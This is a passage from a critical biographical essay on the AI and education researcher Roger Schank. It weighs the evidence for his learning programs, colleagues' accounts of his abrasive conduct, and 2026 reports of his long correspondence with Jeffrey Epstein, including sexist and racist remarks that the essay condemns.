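Bell and colleagues summarized three studies of whether the program worked, all by its own designers. The first looked at how people used the exhibit in the museum and found "strong indications" that it was engaging and usable. The second suggested that it taught facts about the disease effectively. The third examined the counselling task, and the designers concluded that it helped people learn both the facts and when to apply them.

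The available figures come from small samples. Bell (1993), in *The role of anchored instruction*, reported that adults tested at a community church showed "substantial gains" in knowledge of the disease and in confidence about what they had learned. The evaluation used 21 tests taken beforehand and 10 afterwards, so at least 11 of the first tests had no matching second test. If the people who stayed were keener than those who left, the gain will look bigger than it was.

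Even a solid gain would not settle Schank's main claim, that people learn better by doing than by being told. Visitors to any decent exhibit about sickle cell disease will probably leave knowing more about it. Testing the claim would require comparing the program with a good talk or leaflet on the same material, and testing both groups again some months later. The third study comes closest to this comparison, but the designers' summary of it gives no figures. This is weak support for his argument that schools should abandon most of what they do.

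The scenarios were also expensive to make, because each needed its own video, artwork, expert knowledge and programming. Schank proposed a tool to reduce the labour, and the resulting prototype, GBS Builder, let a designer make a new scenario by adapting an old one, as in case-based reasoning. In one example, a designer turns Sickle Cell Counselor into a scenario set in a crime laboratory. The genetic counsellor becomes a forensic scientist, the worried couples become detectives, liver tissue replaces the blood samples, and a chart of lethal doses replaces the Punnett square.

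The designer had to answer the tool's questions and even find the right old case by hand. Bell and colleagues thought that representing enough knowledge for the computer to do the adapting would be "an onerous task". The same problem had affected FRUMP, the news-reading program, a decade earlier.

### What became of his programme

The educators who wrote about Schank in 2023 judged him by how he had influenced their own thinking. Jarche found his "story-centered curricula" helpful while his children were at school. In these curricula, students work in teams on year-long virtual apprenticeships, without classes or tests, and graduate after completing four. Jarche also drew on Schank's remarks about how people understand one another through stories in his professional work. Quinn wrote that Schank "fought for the right things" and that he still uses some of Schank's examples in his presentations.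 One of Quinn's readers, who had heard Schank criticize almost everything in a 2015 keynote in Singapore, credited Schank with a lasting effect on how he thought about learning.

This is good evidence that Schank changed how some training designers work. Neither Jarche nor Quinn reports how much anyone learned from the resulting training.

Schools changed far less, and most still divide the day into subjects, teach a set curriculum and finish with a test, much as they did when Schank wrote his "Student's Bill of Rights". The first article of that document would have abolished multiple-choice tests. His admirers acknowledge how little has changed; the former president of Socratic Arts who replied to Jarche's post wrote that there was "a long way to go to get education on track".

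Schank attributed the resistance to money and self-interest. He wrote in 1992 that companies asked him for forty hours of instruction because they flew trainees in for a working week, and the airfare was the same for three days as for five. In an interview with Edge, John Brockman's website, he said that university requirements "are about politics not education". He argued that professors make their subjects compulsory because, if they lose students, they may lose their jobs or end up teaching something they barely know. His example was Northwestern's requirement in linguistics, the subject of his own doctorate.

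That is surely partly true, but a head teacher with no stake in anyone's job could also have looked at the price of a goal-based scenario and at the church study and decided to wait.

Schank's own organizations had mixed fortunes. Northwestern's School of Education later absorbed the institute as a separate department. He started Cognitive Arts in 1994 to market the institute's software and led it until its sale in 2003. He had more freedom at Carnegie Mellon's new Silicon Valley campus, where as chief education officer he introduced master's degrees built on story-centred curricula instead of traditional courses. Around the same time he founded Socratic Arts. According to the company, he hoped that adults who had enjoyed such training at work would demand it for their children, but few seem to have done so. The academic field fared better. Pea and Linn counted more than 60 universities in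 an international network of learning sciences programmes.

Northwestern's notice and the Socratic Arts tribute both go through Schank's career but omit his job as chief learning officer of Trump University, Donald Trump's business selling courses on real estate and getting rich, from 2005 to 2007. Quinn and Jarche leave it out too. In 2016 Trump agreed to pay $25 million to settle lawsuits over the business, including claims by former students that it had cheated them. The omission makes Schank's later career look tidier than it was. The job has little bearing on whether his methods worked, because the lawsuits were mainly about what the business had promised its customers.

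## How his conduct was judged, and what changed in 2026

Schank's manner was harder to leave out of a tribute than Trump University. Lohr, in the *Times*, called him "outspoken and blustery" and wrote that people in AI saw him as an ornery eccentric. He also described Schank as engaging, articulate and a very effective salesman for his ideas.

Franz Dill, who knew Schank through business, wrote in *Worked with Roger Schank in Early AI* (2023) that he would not call Schank a theorist, but "much more of an adept salesman of the leading edge". Schank was certainly a salesman, and his salesmanship helped to pay for his institute. But he also took apart his own theory of scripts when the evidence went against it, which suggests that he cared about whether his ideas were right as well as whether they sold.

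### Accounts from colleagues and students

Lipton called Schank "a scary guy", especially for junior people in theoretical computer science, because Schank thought little of any research outside AI. Lipton gave the example of a postdoctoral post the department had money for. Schank walked into the office of Alan Perlis, a senior colleague, and started to explain whom he might hire, assuming the post was his to fill. Perlis turned him away because Lipton had already filled it.

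Lipton was not in the room and heard the story from Perlis, but he saw for himself that Schank was upset at first and then treated him with more respect. Lipton concluded that Schank respected anyone who could beat him at "the resource game". The episode ended well for Lipton, since Perlis took his side and Schank later backed him for tenure. A junior colleague who had lost a post to the AI group would presumably give a less favorable account.

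Quinn heard something similar from one of Schank's doctoral graduates, who worked on a team with him. The graduate told him that Schank was deliberately tough on students and used to say "if you can survive me, you can survive anyone". Quinn also remembered a cognitive science conference where Schank's talk caused such a row that the guest speaker, the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, remarked "you guys are weird".

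When Quinn got to know Schank, he found a "deliberate lack of social graces" but also found him generous, willing to learn and as ready to give advice as to ask for it. In a reply to Quinn's post, Elham Arabi recalled meeting Schank at a conference and getting his guidance on pursuing a doctorate.

The former student who replied to Lipton thought the scariness was an act put on by "a nice guy". When Schank turned up late to his students' games of touch football, he would coach whichever side was losing. The student also defended Schank's strictness about theses. Schank would not sign one unless he believed it contributed to AI, whereas Marvin Minsky, by the student's account, had signed one whose methods had nothing to do with how people think.

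The same student wrote that when Schank left Yale, he worked hard to get as many of his remaining students as possible through their degrees. That would be to his credit, but the student had left by 1984 and Schank left in 1989, so this account must be second-hand. The student's own experience covers what the comment calls a "brief period", when Schank did everything he could for the people in his group.

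### Reasons for excusing him

These three witnesses all admit that Schank was harsh or frightening, and each gives a reason not to mind, though some of the reasons are better than others.

Quinn explains Schank's conduct partly by his brilliance, guessing that anyone as clever as Schank "had a reason to be self-confident". That may be true, but Schank was also confident when he was wrong, as when he predicted in 2015 that an AI winter was coming, and people can be sure of their ideas without being rude.

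Calling Schank's manner an act does little to excuse it either. If it was an act, he could have chosen not to put it on. A new student or junior colleague could not have known it was an act, and Lipton, who got on with him, still wrote that he was "scary no matter what".

The graduate's explanation, that the toughness prepared students for worse, is at least a claim about results. But it comes from someone who finished the degree. To judge whether the method worked, one would also need to hear from the students who left and know how those who stayed would have done under a kinder supervisor.

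It also fits badly with Schank's complaint that children at school learn to avoid ridicule, since a laboratory where students had to endure their professor sounds much like those schools.

The people who gave these accounts had mostly benefited from knowing him. Lipton got tenure, Quinn advised his company, and Quinn's informant finished a doctorate. The student from 1984 left without a doctorate, but wrote "That's on me, not Roger". Lipton, Quinn and Dill are all men, and none considers whether Schank treated women differently. Nor do they discuss Black students or colleagues, or the programmers and artists who worked at his institute without the protection of a professorship.

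People seldom post grievances under an obituary, so the lack of complaints in these threads is weak evidence that nobody had any. In 2023 a reader could reasonably have thought Schank was difficult but meant well. His emails to Epstein make it harder to believe that he meant well.

### The Epstein correspondence

Jeffrey Epstein was a financier who cultivated scientists and paid for some of their research. In 2008 a Florida court convicted him of soliciting a minor for prostitution. He died in jail in 2019 after his arrest on federal sex trafficking charges. On 30 January 2026 the US Department of Justice released a large batch of files about him.

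Lily Ogburn and Jerry Wu, who write a newsletter about Northwestern, searched the Epstein files for mentions of the university and found Schank's name. Their article, *Northwestern professor emeritus kept in touch with Jeffrey Epstein for years*, describes the two men regularly exchanging messages about Schank's AI work, higher education and everyday matters, "much like friends would". *The Daily Northwestern* then published the fullest account, *Late Northwestern professor maintained long-term relationship with Epstein*, on 10 February 2026. The *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* ran its own story on 1 March, with Schank's time at Carnegie Mellon as the local connection.

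The table separates what a diligent obituary writer could have found in early 2023 from what came out with the files.

| Date | What Schank did | Public when he died? |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Attended a conference for scientists on Epstein's private island | Yes, he described it to *Slate* in 2019 |
| 2009 | Visited Epstein in jail | Yes, *The Palm Beach Post* reported it |
| 2009 | Wrote that Epstein had "suffered injustice" | No |
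| 2009–2017 | Exchanged most of the released emails with him | No |
| 2010 | Wrote to him that women lack the focus that intelligence needs | No |
| 2011, 2012 and 2014 | Met him, according to the files | No |
| 2014 | Introduced a Northwestern colleague to him | No |
| 2019 | Told *Slate* that Epstein "was a good guy" | Yes |

The Daily Northwestern notes that Lohr's 2023 obituary in the *Times* mentioned the 2002 conference and a "brush with controversy" over Epstein. "Brush" suggests something short, but the dates of the emails show that the friendship continued for at least eight years after Epstein's conviction. Schank's name appears more than 1,500 times in the January files, though that figure counts mentions, not separate emails.

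Schank also stood by Epstein in public. In the *Slate* interview, he asked the reporter to "put the 14-year-olds out of the picture", and conceded that they made even him think Epstein was a bad man, but still called Epstein a good man. That interview was already available to the colleagues and institutions that left Epstein out of their tributes in 2023, although the emails were not.

Schank must have known what Epstein was accused of. In June 2009 he passed on to Epstein a story that a woman had overheard two fifteen-year-olds planning to visit Epstein's house so they could sue him. Epstein asked Schank to find out who the teenagers were. The Daily Northwestern and the newsletter both took the story as a warning, and neither reports whether Schank did what Epstein asked.

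The Daily Northwestern writes that Schank grew concerned as more came out about Epstein, but the messages it cites read more like worry for his friend, or for himself, than concern for the victims. In 2013 he forwarded a television company's enquiry about the criminal case to Epstein and asked, with an obscenity, what it was. In 2015, after a Spanish newspaper wrote about Epstein and the Duke of York, he asked whether something serious was happening or whether Epstein was worried.

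Some of the correspondence was professional. Schank sent Epstein chapters of a book and posts from his education blog, and Epstein asked him about AI. Schank often signed with his Northwestern title or added a link to his website.

He also put at least three other Northwestern professors in touch with Epstein. One was evidently Christopher Riesbeck, Schank's former student and long-time colleague. Ogburn and Wu report in *Several Northwestern professors mentioned in Epstein files* that Riesbeck and Epstein emailed briefly in 2014 about a programming course Riesbeck had helped develop, and arranged a phone call. Nothing in the exchange reflects badly on Riesbeck, but it reflects worse on Schank, who knew Epstein's history well and was using a colleague's trust to give Epstein another academic contact.

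### His remarks about women and Black experts

In January 2010 Schank emailed Epstein "a simpler explanation about women and intelligence". He wrote that intelligence comes partly from "real focus", which women rarely have because they are "first and foremost focussed on what others are thinking and feeling". Epstein replied that there were no really smart women.

In the email, Schank presented a stereotype as a cognitive theory and gave no evidence for it. This is worse than an ordinary prejudice because intelligence was his own subject. He also relied on intuition in his research, but other people could test the results, as Bower and colleagues did with scripts.

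Later that month he described a business associate to Epstein as "very smart (for a girl)" and added a judgement of her looks. Krigsman's report for a Colorado radio station, *Former scientist Roger Schank wrote Jeffrey Epstein to visit CU Boulder*, also quotes the next line, in which Schank asks Epstein to meet her briefly in New York. Schank was recommending a woman he did business with, and he treated her looks as part of the recommendation.

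The two men regularly belittled the intelligence of other experts, and The Daily Northwestern reports that Schank repeatedly used a racial slur for Black experts. The paper does not print the messages containing the slur or name the people he was writing about, so readers cannot tell whether they were colleagues, rivals or strangers, though it is hard to think of a context that would excuse it.

Schank started the exchange about women himself and set out his reasons at some length, which suggests that he meant what he said. One could argue that he was playing up to a crude friend and saying things he would not have said elsewhere, since he seemed to crave Epstein's attention and once complained that it was "not like you to totally ignore me".

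The emails cannot show how he treated the women and Black people who worked for him. He wrote them in his sixties and early seventies, long after he had left Yale and after he had run the institute at Northwestern. Wendy Lehnert and Janet Kolodner both trained in his laboratory at Yale and went on to do important work, so he was at least willing to take on women. Their success is weak evidence of what it was like to work there, and no evidence about anyone who gave up.

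Schank spent decades deciding whom to admit, hire and recommend, and whose thesis to sign. The emails still give good reason to ask whether his belief that women could seldom focus well enough to be brilliant affected some of those decisions. Answering that would take testimony from former students and staff, or the records of whom he admitted and how they fared.

The published emails do not show Schank taking part in Epstein's abuse, and none of these reports accuses him of a crime or says that Epstein paid for his research. Schank had published his main ideas about language and memory by 1982, and he had founded the institute thirteen years before the conference on the island, so the correspondence does not affect whether those ideas were right.

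All this assumes that the emails are genuine. Whitford (2026), in *Epstein Email That Precipitated Botstein's Resignation 'Highly Suspicious'*, reported that a forensic investigation had found strong grounds to doubt a 2014 exchange attributed to Epstein and Leon Botstein, the former president of Bard College. Those doubts do not extend to Schank's emails. Schank had also talked about his friendship with Epstein himself, so the evidence for it does not depend on any single message. The evidence for his remarks about women and Black experts comes only from the emails, but the remarks recur in several of them, so one altered message is unlikely to explain them.

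### Responses to the emails

Northwestern's engineering school praised Schank warmly in 2023. On 9 February 2026, a university spokesperson told The Daily Northwestern only that "we are aware of the documents involving this individual", and the university declined to comment further. In the statement, Northwestern distanced itself somewhat from Schank but did not give a view of his conduct or say whether anyone would look into his time there.

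Statements about Schank from Yale, Carnegie Mellon, the Cognitive Science Society or the International Society of the Learning Sciences are hard to find. One likely reason is that he was dead and could not be suspended from teaching. Yale acted quickly over David Gelernter, a computer science professor whose emails also appeared in the files. According to Fortune (2026), it stopped him from teaching his class while it reviewed his conduct, and said it did not condone his "described manner of providing recommendations for his students". Schank's note about the business associate is open to much the same complaint. A university could still ask his former students how he had treated them.

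People outside his field were blunter. *CMU finally shows up in Epstein files* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, calls him a "creepy-ass computer scientist" in passing before discussing someone else's research on cheating. The post does not discuss Schank's work, but it is a fair example of how he now looks to an academic with no ties to him.

The Daily Northwestern, the newsletter and Krigsman do not quote any former student or colleague on the emails. Krigsman includes praise from Jon Revelos, who earned a master's degree at the institute in 1994 and had told Northwestern that Schank's influence set the course of his whole career. The emails do not contradict Revelos's account of what Schank did for him.
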